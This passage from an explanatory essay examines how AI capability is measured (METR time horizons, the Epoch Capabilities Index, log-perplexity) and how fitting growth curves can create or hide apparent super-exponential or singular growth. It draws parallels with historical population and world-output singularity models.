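METR's curve also assumes that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. On that assumption, going from 3 minutes to 30 is as big a step as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's public results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They replaced the logarithm with a flexible rising curve *f*, the same for every AI:

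log(p/(1 − p)) = α − βf(log t)

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success, α is the AI's ability, and f(log t) is the difficulty of a typical task of length *t*. The function *f* is a spline, a smooth curve made of several pieces, fitted to the data. A fuller version of the model also allows each task to be harder or easier than is typical for its length.

The fitted curve is mostly close to straight but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Within that range, tasks that take a person much longer are hardly any harder for an AI. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. An AI with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon had similar chances of success on tasks of every length.

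To test whether the flat stretch was an artifact of the fit, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly left out a fifth of the task families and predicted the results on them. By central estimates, both versions of their model beat the straight-line assumption on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from GPT-4-era AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The curves nearly coincide for the strongest AIs, so the correction changes the earlier part of the trend more than the recent part. They also found that an AI's repeated attempts at the same task all had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Eight runs therefore provide less information than eight independent observations.

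If difficulty barely rises over a range of task lengths, steady progress can look like acceleration. Suppose that ability rises at a constant pace, which normally multiplies the horizon by ten each year, and that 30-minute tasks are harder than 2-minute tasks by only a fifth of a year's progress. The horizon would then rise fifteenfold, from 2 to 30 minutes, in about ten weeks instead of the usual 14 months. An analyst whose data stopped there would see a dramatic speed-up, although ability had not accelerated.

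METR's published horizons mostly avoid this problem, somewhat by accident, because METR's straight-line fit uses each AI's results on tasks of all lengths, which smooths over the flat part. When Nguyen and Fithian shifted and stretched their ability scores to fit METR's scale, the scores almost matched METR's horizons, and matched them more closely than the corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability than of human time. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend in the chart. But they see no reason why difficulty should keep rising in a straight line once tasks take longer than a day, and another flat or steep stretch there would distort future horizons.

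### Building the Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI needs no human timings. It uses item-response theory, a branch of statistics that examiners use to compare candidates who sat different papers. As *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out the method, a model's score on a benchmark should be close to

σ(a(θ − b))

where θ (theta) is the model's ability and *b* is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The slope *a* sets how sharply scores rise as ability passes difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

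The fitting procedure starts with only the scores and estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together most closely reproduce them. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models with no test in common can still be compared through other models that share tests with both.

A single model's estimate is easiest to follow when each benchmark's slope a and difficulty b are already fixed. Solving the formula for θ gives θ = b + log(score/(1 − score))/a. The table applies this to a hypothetical model.

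| Benchmark | Slope *a* | Difficulty *b* | Model's score | Implied ability θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 0 | 88% | 1.99 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 50% | 2.00 |
| Hard | 3 | 2.5 | 18% | 1.99 |

The model's ability is about 2. Real scores never agree so neatly, and the fit then settles on a compromise.

The data don't determine the zero or the unit of this scale. Predicted scores stay the same if 5 is added to every ability and difficulty, or if all of them are doubled and the slopes halved. The paper therefore sets the slope of WinoGrande, a benchmark of common-sense reasoning, to 1 and its difficulty to 0. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations that relies on the ECI, reports that the published index instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In the WinoGrande-based units, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has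 2.65. With those as the fixed points, one unit equals about 24 index points and the invented model would score about 134.5.

The method reduces many skills to one number, so its predictions for individual benchmarks can be wrong. Claude models, for example, do better than predicted on a benchmark of software fixes and worse on one that tests identifying where a photograph was taken. The weighting is also somewhat arbitrary, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence. At the top of the scale, few models have scored well on the newest benchmarks, and according to the paper, the method may overestimate how hard those benchmarks are.

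### Building log-perplexity

Log-perplexity measures how well a base model predicts text, without using any tasks. The model reads a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss on each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. Log-perplexity is the average loss over the text, and perplexity is *e* raised to that average.

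Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The losses are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, and their average, 1.15, is the log-perplexity. The perplexity is about 3.2, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.2 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0.

Pachocki describes training as building a compressor, which is mathematically equivalent to building a predictor. The higher the probability a model assigns to a text, the fewer bits it takes to store that text using the model. He thinks progress in building better compressors is the key to understanding advances in AI, because most other techniques harness the intelligence that this training produces.

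The figures are comparable only if every model is tested on the same text and none of them trained on it. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham say that OpenAI's series covers 13 base models since GPT-3.5 and uses a fixed set of held-out data from the company's codebase.

Even on a fixed text, a model's average loss per token depends on how it splits the text into tokens. If another model assigns the four-token text above the same overall probability but splits it into three longer tokens, its average loss is 1.54 instead of 1.15. OpenAI switched to a different set of tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), relays a concern that the published series may not correct for the switch. If the newer tokens are longer and OpenAI made no correction, the early part of the curve would look too flat, which would exaggerate the later acceleration.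 Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove the problem. Ord has also suggested that the shape of the curve might be a measurement artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts but considers possible. OpenAI acknowledges that the amount of held-out data is small.

Loss does not reflect later training, so GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar figures despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that period came mostly from later training and from reasoning models. A loss figure is also hard to interpret. Commenting on OpenAI's chart, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

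### One history, several growth laws

All three measures rank AI models, but a growth law also depends on the size of the steps between models. Ord argues that AI researchers rarely discuss how to assign those sizes.

His example is chess. In the Bradley–Terry model, each player has a strength, and the odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. An Elo rating is the logarithm of that strength, scaled so that a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. The table shows a program that gains 100 Elo points a year against an unchanging opponent, ignoring draws.

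| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The progress of chess programs is linear in Elo, exponential in odds, and close to a plateau in games won. The use of Elo may fully explain the contrast that papers sometimes draw between "merely linear" progress in chess and faster progress elsewhere.

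The ECI behaves like Elo. In its formula, the odds score/(1 − score) equal e^(a(θ − b)), where θ is ability, so a constant gain in ability multiplies the odds by a constant factor. Ability is also roughly linear in the logarithm of the time horizon. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that the horizon in minutes is about e^(3.69θ − 4.58), which explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. This gives 7 minutes for GPT-4o, with an ability of 1.77, and three hours for GPT-5, at 2.65. A steady gain of 0.55 units a year then corresponds to a horizon that doubles about every four months, so the same progress is linear in ability and exponential in time horizon.

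If *B* = log *A*, then d*B*/dt = (d*A*/dt)/*A*, so the rate of change of *B* is the proportional growth rate of *A*. When *A* grows exponentially, that rate is constant and *B* rises in a straight line. The next table gives four cases.

| Growth of *A* | Growth of *B* = log *A* |
|---|---|
| e^t (exponential) | t (linear) |
| e^(t²) (super-exponential) | t² (slower than exponential) |
| e^(e^t) (super-exponential) | e^t (exponential) |
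| 1/(t* − t) (hyperbolic) | −log(t* − t) (slower than any hyperbola, but infinite at t*) |

Super-exponential growth can therefore disappear when an analyst takes logarithms, and appear when an analyst undoes them. Any series that keeps rising becomes a straight line if the analyst scores each level of capability by the year AI reached it. A finding of super-exponential growth, or of none, means little until the analyst has said what the scale is and why it matters.

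A singularity is more robust to the choice of measure. Ord calls two measures "similar" if each grows without bound whenever the other does. *A* and log *A* are similar, so if *A* becomes infinite on a date t*, log *A* does too. In his smooth model, *f* has to exceed roughly *A* log *A* log(log *A*) and so on to produce a singularity, and this threshold is the same for all similar measures.

This helps less in practice than in theory. Every recorded series is finite, so an analyst can only infer a singularity from how the curve bends, which depends on the scale. Epoch AI, for example, fitted a hyperbola to the logarithm of the time horizon. In hours, that curve is e^(b/(t* − t)) times a constant, and near t* it climbs faster than any hyperbola. A horizon that was hyperbolic in hours would bend much more gently on the logarithmic scale, as in the last row of the table, and Epoch AI did not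 include that shape among the eight curves it tried. An analyst could therefore reject a hyperbola on the logarithmic scale even if the horizon in hours followed one.

### Measures that reach infinity harmlessly

If one measure has a ceiling and the other does not, the two are not similar, and even a singularity can depend on the choice between them. Log-perplexity cannot fall below zero. Suppose it starts at 1 and falls by 0.1 a year, in a straight line. Its reciprocal is 2 after five years, 5 after eight and 10 after nine, and becomes infinite in the tenth, which is exact hyperbolic growth. (Real text is never perfectly predictable, so the loss would level off first.)

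Ord borrows the distinction between coordinate and essential singularities from physics. A coordinate singularity comes from the choice of measure and disappears under a better one, while an essential singularity remains under any measure. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had a singularity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came only from the choice of coordinates.

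Ord sees the same possibility in the time horizon, which resembles the mean time between failures that engineers use. Suppose an AI has a 92% chance of working for an hour without a fatal mistake, and this chance rises by two percentage points a year. If each hour is independent of the others, the 50% time horizon is about 8 hours in the first year, then 11, 17 and 34 hours in the next three. In the fifth year, reliability reaches 100% and the horizon becomes infinite. The time horizon therefore grows super-exponentially while reliability rises linearly to its maximum.

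An AI with an infinite horizon would never fail at the kinds of task in the benchmark, however long they were. It might still lack creativity or the ability to go on learning, which the benchmark does not test, and another system might solve far harder problems with far less computing power. Ord also doubts that an infinite horizon would set off a wider explosion, because the horizon measures how long an AI can keep going and is only weak evidence of how fast the next AI will arrive. The benchmark also has a practical limit, as METR said that the version in use when Ord wrote could not measure horizons beyond 16 hours.

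One variant of the measure has already come close to diverging. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task on which an AI is still more reliable than METR's human participants, the point where the AI and human success curves cross. On the same data, this horizon doubles every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubles every 6.8 months. For Claude Opus 4.5, it is 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, according to *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*. METR's 50% estimate for that model is 320 minutes.

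The figure is so large because two nearly parallel curves cross very far away, and a small change in either moves the crossing a long way. If people with better incentives would do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 drops to 35.9 minutes. The estimated date at which AI matches human reliability is much less sensitive, moving only from early to late 2026.

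## Fitting growth curves and comparing them

To test for super-exponential growth, an analyst who has a capability measure must still choose which AI models to include, what scale to measure errors on, which curves to fit, how to account for some curves being more flexible than others, and how to check the curves' predictions. A mistake in any of these choices can create an apparent acceleration or hide a real one.

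### Which models count

Most analysts keep only models that scored higher than every earlier release. Ge and colleagues, for example, used 15 of the 28 models in METR's data. Leaving out the rest makes sense because small or cheap models are weak evidence of how far the technology has come. The alternative is to include every main numbered release from the leading companies, whether or not it set a record. Epoch AI tried both lists and two daily series, one using the best score so far and the other rising in a straight line from one record to the next. Its main conclusions were the same with all four.

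Either list can have gaps. METR publishes its estimates on the page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and warns readers not to treat it as a complete record of the most capable models. After its May 2026 update, the page still had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

The starting date also affects the fit. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis of METR's results, mainly uses recent models. Adding models from before mid-2024 put a kink in the series that no single smooth curve fit well. An accelerating curve can approximate such a kink with a gradual bend, even if growth was steady on both sides of it.

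### The scale of the errors

The standard way to fit a curve is least squares, which means choosing the parameters that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and each AI model's measured score. With time horizons, the gaps can be measured in minutes or in logarithms of minutes, and the two can produce very different curves.

GPT-4 has a time horizon of about 4 minutes and GPT-5 has one of about 137 minutes. A curve that is 20% too high for both misses GPT-4 by 0.8 minutes and GPT-5 by 27. Least squares fitting squares these errors, so the GPT-5 error counts almost 1,200 times as much. A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models. On a logarithmic scale, the two errors count equally.

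Logarithms usually suit time horizons better, because the uncertainty is roughly proportional to the horizon. In November 2025, METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. Both ends differ from the estimate by a factor of about 2.2.

Curves should be fitted and scored on the same scale if they are to be compared. Ge and colleagues reported a mean squared error of 27 for their S-shaped curve and 340 for METR's exponential. But they had fitted the S-curve to minutes and METR had fitted the exponential to logarithms, so scoring both in minutes favored the S-curve, which they acknowledged was unfair. Their S-curve was steepest on 6 June 2025. A curve of that type is halfway to its ceiling at its steepest point, so the time horizon it projected could never rise much above five hours. By early March 2026, METR had estimated a time horizon of about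 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

### Penalising extra parameters

A straight line, *y* = *a* + *bt*, has two parameters. A quadratic, *y* = *a* + *bt* + *ct*², has three, and becomes a straight line when *c* is zero. The best quadratic therefore fits at least as well as the best line, even when growth is steady and the only bends come from noise.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) corrects for this by charging a price for each parameter:

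BIC = *k* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*

Here *k* is the number of parameters, *n* the number of observations and *L* the likelihood, which measures how probable the data are under the best-fitting version of the curve. The curve with the lowest BIC wins. For a least-squares fit with normally distributed errors of constant size, the formula becomes, apart from a constant that is the same for every curve,

BIC = *n* ln(RSS/*n*) + *k* ln *n*

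where RSS is the sum of the squared gaps.

With 15 models, one more parameter adds ln 15, or about 2.7, to the BIC, so a quadratic has a lower BIC than a straight line only if it reduces the RSS by more than 16.5%. With 50 models, the threshold is 7.5%. If the analyst considered the two curves equally likely beforehand, a BIC difference of 2 corresponds to odds of roughly 2.7 to 1, and a difference of 10 to about 150 to 1.

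BIC values are comparable only if the models are fitted to the same data, and minutes and logarithms of minutes count as different data. To compare a fit to logarithms with a fit to minutes, the analyst has to add 2Σ ln *h* to the BIC of the logarithmic fit, summing over all the measured horizons *h*.

The parameter count also does not reflect limits the analyst places on a curve. Epoch AI required *c* to be zero or more in its quadratic, so that curve could show acceleration or steady growth but never a slowdown. Of the eight curves it fitted, only the two that allowed separate straight lines could show a slowdown.

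### Predicting later models

A stricter check is to fit each curve to only the earlier data and see how well it predicts the later data. Expanding-window cross-validation repeats this, adding one more observation to the fit each time.

Suppose seven models come out six months apart, and their time horizons, counted in doublings since the first model, are 0, 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The first window contains four models.

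| Models in the fit | Line's prediction | Quadratic's prediction | Next model's actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 4 | 5.0 | 6.25 | 5 |
| First 5 | 6.3 | 6.8 | 6 |
| First 6 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7 |

On the first four models, the quadratic has a sixth of the line's squared error, and BIC favours it by almost six points. But its predictions are worse, with a root-mean-square error of 0.89 doublings against 0.29 for the line. The extra doubling between the third and fourth models was a one-off jump, and the quadratic extrapolates it as a continuing acceleration. BIC does badly here because it is a large-sample approximation, and four observations are far too few.

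Epoch AI started with at least four or five observations and scored each curve on its predictions for the next model and for all models in the following 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose the six-month errors as its main measure in advance, so that it could not pick the period with the most striking result. It then repeated the comparison, removing one observation at a time, or a tenth of the days in the daily series. Any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials counted as one of the best. Epoch AI calls this technique approximate and gives no formal error rate.

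Holding out scattered results is an easier test of a curve than holding out the latest ones, because the curve only has to fill gaps between known points. The reanalysis of METR's data compared four growth curves in this way and found almost no difference in accuracy. Yet its straight line (exponential growth in the time horizon) projects a one-month horizon in September 2028, and its quadratic projects one in November 2027.

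Even with an expanding window, the analyst usually knows the whole series when choosing which curves to try. A published forecast avoids that problem. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reviews one that Cotra made in January 2026. The long-run exponential trend implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours in case growth had sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. By March, the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had convinced her that her forecast was much too conservative. That estimate had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which already included her median for December. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, close to her median, but on a new and harder set of tasks.

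### A hyperbola that seemed to win

A 2025 post on the web forum LessWrong, *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates*, is a clear example of a mismatch of scales. Its author fitted METR's time horizons, including the recent figure for GPT-5, with the curve

H = C/(t_S − t)^q

where *H* is the time horizon, t_S the date of the singularity and *C* a constant. In the basic feedback equation, dA/dt = kA^r, the exponent *q* corresponds to r = 1 + 1/q, so *q* = 1 means r = 2 and *q* = 2 means r = 1.5.

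With *q* = 1, the reported mean squared error was a third of the exponential's. The error kept falling as *q* increased to 40. The author limited *q* to 3 for a separate reason, arguing that an AI that could do month-long tasks would be able to do any human cognitive task, so the singularity should follow within a few months of a one-month horizon. The post attributed this idea to a METR researcher, who replied that he had not meant to suggest it.

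A reader with the username gjm then checked the code and found that it fitted the hyperbola to the raw time horizons but the exponential to their logarithms. The post compared the two curves' errors on the raw horizons, although only the hyperbola had been fitted to minimise that error.

When gjm fitted both curves to the raw horizons, the exponential had a total error of 0.107, against 0.141 for the hyperbola with *q* = 2. The exponential from the original code had an error of about 1.29, so changing only the fitting method reduced the exponential's error twelvefold. The exponential also fit better when gjm fitted both curves to the logarithms of the horizons. The post's author agreed and added a correction at the top.

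The steady improvement in fit up to *q* = 40 had been a warning sign. The hyperbola's proportional growth rate is q/(t_S − t), which barely changes over a few years if *q* is large and the singularity is decades away. The hyperbola is then almost an exponential, so a fit that keeps improving as *q* rises is approaching exponential growth.

The corrected result does not show that growth had been steady since 2019. When gjm fitted an exponential to the raw horizons, the doubling time was about 4.5 months, while Kwa and colleagues had found about seven months by fitting the logarithms of the horizons. The newest models largely determine the raw fit, so its shorter doubling time is consistent with a recent speed-up.

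All three of the post's singularity dates have now passed.

| *q* | Singularity date | METR's nearest new estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 | 2 hours 42 minutes (19 November 2025) |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 | at least 16 hours (8 May 2026) |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 | up to 27 hours (20 November 2026) |

Time horizons rose quickly over that year but did not become infinite. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March, and its middle estimate for the model was at the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. The 95% interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

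The curve with *q* = 3 fit surprisingly well at first but later failed. According to the post, it would reach a one-month horizon 0.30 years before its singularity, which determines the rest of the curve. If a month is 167 working hours, the curve gives nearly 5 hours for mid-November 2025 and about 15 hours for mid-March 2026. Both values lie within METR's ranges for the models it tested at those times. The curve then reaches a month in late July and infinity in mid-November, when the highest public estimate was still 27 hours.

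### Why singularity dates are unstable

On a hyperbola, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, and the date of the singularity is extremely sensitive to that fraction. Suppose the latest doubling took six months. If each doubling takes 90% as long as the one before, the next takes 5.4 months and the singularity comes in 4.5 years. If each takes 95% as long, the next takes 5.7 months and the singularity comes in 9.5 years. A difference of about nine days in the next doubling time moves the singularity by five years.

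Time horizons are far too noisy to reveal such a difference. With a six-month doubling time, a 20% error in one horizon shifts the apparent date of a doubling by more than a month and a half.

The exponent *q* and the date t_S can also compensate for each other. Doubling both *q* and the time left until the singularity leaves the current growth rate unchanged. The two curves then differ only in how they bend, and over a short period the bend is slight. In the LessWrong post, each increase of 1 in *q* moved the singularity about six months later.

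Researchers had the same problem with population data, long before they had AI data. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* reports that direct fits gave many different solutions whose typical errors differed by at most a few percent. It therefore fixes the singularity date first and plots the logarithm of the data against the logarithm of the time remaining, where a hyperbola is a straight line with slope −*q*. This gives a stable value of *q* for each assumed date, but the analyst still has to choose the date.

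Brée, Challet and Peirano (2010), in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*, studied power laws with added oscillations that get faster as the singularity approaches. Some analysts use these curves to predict stock market crashes. The paper calls them "sloppy" because some combinations of parameters strongly affect the fit while others, including the singularity date, hardly affect it. The researchers tested the method on artificial data imitating the run-up to Hong Kong's 1987 crash and found even that case borderline. They concluded that the usual methods probably give too narrow a range of possible dates.

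The reanalysis of METR's data found an even weaker constraint. It used Bayesian statistics, in which the analyst gives each unknown a starting probability distribution, called the prior, and updates it with the data. When the reanalysis included a curve with a singularity, the distribution for the singularity date barely changed from the prior, so any date such a fit produces comes almost entirely from the analyst's starting assumptions.

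S-curves have the same weakness, since the data can constrain the height of the ceiling as poorly as they constrain the singularity date. METR explains that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings.

### Release schedules and linked records

More frequent releases can look like faster progress. Suppose a company's research doubles capability every six months, and it releases its best model once a year. Its best public model is then six months old on average. Switching to monthly releases cuts that average to half a month. The switch adds nearly one extra doubling to the series of the best score available each day, although research has not sped up. An analyst who fits a smooth curve across the switch may mistake this one-time gain for acceleration.

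Epoch AI's interpolated series avoids the problem by drawing a straight line between records. Plotting each model only at its release date also avoids it, but gives a year of monthly releases twelve times the weight of a year with one release. Interpolation weights the years equally, but it turns a few models into hundreds of daily values. An analyst who entered those values into the BIC formula as separate observations would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

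Even the records are not independent observations. Each one has to beat the last, so errors in the scores affect which models enter the series. If ten equally capable models took a test with random errors, on average about three would set a record, counting the first, and the final record would be about 1.5 standard deviations above their true level. A lucky high score can also keep the next, slightly better model out of the series. Using all named releases avoids this selection, but the models are still related in other ways.

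One such link is the shared set of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR's tasks belong to 79 families and that results within a family are correlated. METR reduces the weight of large families for this reason, but if a family suits a new generation of models, all their scores will be too high. Changes in the analysis can also affect neighbouring models together. In March 2026, METR fixed a modelling mistake that had made recent growth look faster than it was. The fix lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less.

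Shared errors weaken the evidence for a curve even when it fits well. Suppose a quadratic fitted to 15 models has an RSS 30% lower than a straight line's. If the models' errors are independent, BIC favours the quadratic by 2.6 points. If the errors are so correlated that the 15 models carry only as much information as five independent ones, the advantage falls to about 0.2 points, which is practically a tie. Leaving out a whole block of neighbouring models, as Epoch AI did with its daily series, shows whether the result depends on one cluster, but it cannot detect an error that affects every recent model.

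## Earlier tests on population and economic output

METR's series of time horizons begins in 2019, but estimates of world population and economic output go back thousands of years. Researchers fitted hyperbolas to these estimates decades before anyone measured AI models. The singularity date of the most famous fit passed in November 2026.

### A date for infinite population

In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in the journal *Science*. They had collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and fitted the curve

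N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where *N* is population and *t* is the year. In the basic feedback equation this corresponds to an exponent *r* of about 2. Each doubling takes about half the time left before the singularity, which means 34 years from 1960, then 17, then 8.

In most species, crowding slows population growth because individuals compete for food and space. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that people are different because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might overcome hazards better and grow faster.

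The curve's typical error was about 7% over nearly two thousand years. The paper also estimated how accurately earlier rulers could have dated the singularity from the evidence of their time: Charlemagne to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These margins assume that the law is true and measure only how precisely the data determine its parameters, so the fact that they shrink does not confirm the law.

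The 1960 fit had a margin of 5.5 years either way. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster, who had wanted to persuade people to act on population growth and did not expect the singularity to arrive. Von Foerster's paper proposed a "peoplo-stat" to hold the population steady, which by its calculations would require cutting the birth rate by about half.

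The population figures in Kremer (1993), *Population Growth and Technological Change*, show how the formula began to fail.

| Decade | Yearly growth, formula | Yearly growth, actual | Population at end, formula | Population at end, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 1.6% | 2.0% | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion |
| 1970s | 1.9% | 1.9% | 4.0 billion | 4.5 billion |
| 1980s | 2.4% | 1.8% | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |

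Population growth peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper came out, and by the 1980s it was well below the formula's rate. But the population had started the period above the curve and pulled further ahead in the 1960s, so it took a long time to fall behind. In 1987, Umpleby published an article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The population fell below the forecast only around 1993, according to Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026). Anyone who checked only the size of the population would have noticed the failure at least a decade later than someone who checked its growth rate.

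After that the gap widened quickly. The formula gives 17 billion people for the start of 2016 and 96 billion for the start of 2025. TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) gives the actual figure in October 2026 as about 8.3 billion. The birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, roughly the cut the 1960 paper called for. A United Nations forecast in Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026) has the population peaking at 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

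### Kremer's mechanism

Kremer explained the hyperbola with two economic assumptions. The first is that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, and that an invention costs the same to make however many people use it. More people therefore produce more ideas for everyone to use, and the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. The second, from the economist Thomas Malthus, is that when technology improves, the population grows until income per person returns to its old level. If landowners receive a third of output, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

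Combining the two assumptions gives

(dp/dt)/p = gp/(1 − α)

where *p* is population, *g* is research productivity per person and 1 − α is land's share of output. The growth rate of population is then proportional to population itself, which again means r = 2.

Kremer tested whether the growth rate of world population was proportional to its size, using estimates going back to one million BC. The growth rate rose from about 0.0003% a year at the start to 2% in the 1960s, so steady exponential growth describes the series very poorly. Strict proportionality fits only roughly, because the population rose about 24,000-fold over that period while its growth rate rose about 6,800-fold. Growth also stopped altogether between AD 200 and 400 and between 1600 and 1650, and the population shrank in the century of the Black Death.

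The other evidence comes from societies that had no technological contact with one another. Those that started with more people later had faster growth in both technology and population. There are few such cases, but they test the mechanism without relying on the shape of a single curve.

The simple model cannot account for the slowdown in population growth after the 1960s, as Kremer acknowledged. In a fuller version, population takes time to respond to better technology, so incomes gradually rise. If people have fewer children once they are rich enough, population growth eventually falls. A larger population may still produce more ideas, but those ideas no longer lead to more people. For most of history, incomes were too low for this effect to appear, so even a perfect fit to the earlier data could not have shown that growth would slow.

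### Roodman's model of world output

Once better technology raises incomes instead of population, total output may be a better quantity to follow. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, modelled gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE onwards. Leaving out random shocks, the model is roughly

growth rate = s × y^B

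where *y* is output and *s* is a constant. This is the basic feedback equation with *r* = 1 + *B*, so growth is hyperbolic whenever *B* is above 0. Roodman's estimate for *B* was about 0.55, so each doubling of output should raise the growth rate by about 46%.

The model is stochastic, so chance also affects growth at every step. It predicts a probability distribution for each observation, and a plague or a war therefore does not automatically refute it. Most observations fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of their predicted distributions, which Roodman presents as a good fit. Only about a fifth should fall in that band if the predicted distributions are right, so the model's ranges were wider than most of the data required.

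Projected forward from 2019, Roodman's model implies that output will almost certainly explode, with a median date of 2047. According to Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, it also gives a 50% chance that output will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043. Standard extrapolations give annual growth of about 3% or less.

The model fits recent growth badly. Ignoring the shocks, a curve with *B* = 0.55 that goes to infinity in 2047 implies that output was growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019, more than twice the 3% used in the standard extrapolations. The model does not capture this slower growth because its only input is the level of output, so a long spell of slow growth lowers its forecast only if output ends up lower. Roodman conceded that the model poorly reproduces the stable growth of recent decades, and suggested that one with several variables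 might do better.

Roodman did not take the prediction of infinite output literally either. If the model includes natural resources, output can explode and then collapse instead of becoming infinite. He inferred that the world economy tends towards instability over the long term. A later version, Roodman (2026), keeps 2047 as the median year for the explosion and adds that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth.

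### Doubts about the old numbers

Garfinkel (2020) argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that estimates of pre-modern growth are too unreliable to establish a smooth hyperbolic law. A few separate changes in the growth rate, especially the Industrial Revolution, might explain the record just as well.

Kremer took many of his population figures from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note for the book *What We Owe the Future*, points out that the economic historian Angus Maddison also drew heavily on that atlas for everything before 1500. DeLong (1998) built a series for world output on Kremer's population figures. One of DeLong's two methods estimated incomes before 1820 by assuming a constant relationship between population growth and income per person. Any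 acceleration in the population figures then reappears in the output figures, so the two series are not independent evidence for feedback.

The 1960 formula gives a population of 95 million for the year 1, while Kremer's series has 170 million. The formula's typical error of 7% is therefore a better measure of how closely it fits the 24 estimates in the 1960 paper than of how closely it matches the number of people who were alive.

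Garfinkel also tested the strict version of the law, in which the growth rate is proportional to the level (*B* = 1), and rejected it. In a comment on Garfinkel's post, Roodman replied that the important question is whether *B* is above 0, because every such value leads to a singularity. Rejecting *B* = 1 leaves the other positive values open. But Roodman's estimate of 0.55 doesn't rule out a series of separate changes in the growth rate, because a smooth accelerating curve can also fit the data they produce.

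The debate did not settle the matter. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* described accelerating growth as a reasonable but ambiguous fit to the data, and its author was far from confident.

### Growth in phases

The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed an alternative in *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998). He adjusted DeLong's series and described two million years of world output as three periods of exponential growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each period, and about a hundred times as fast as in the period before. Hanson thought this weakly suggested that another period might begin within a century, with output doubling in days instead of years.

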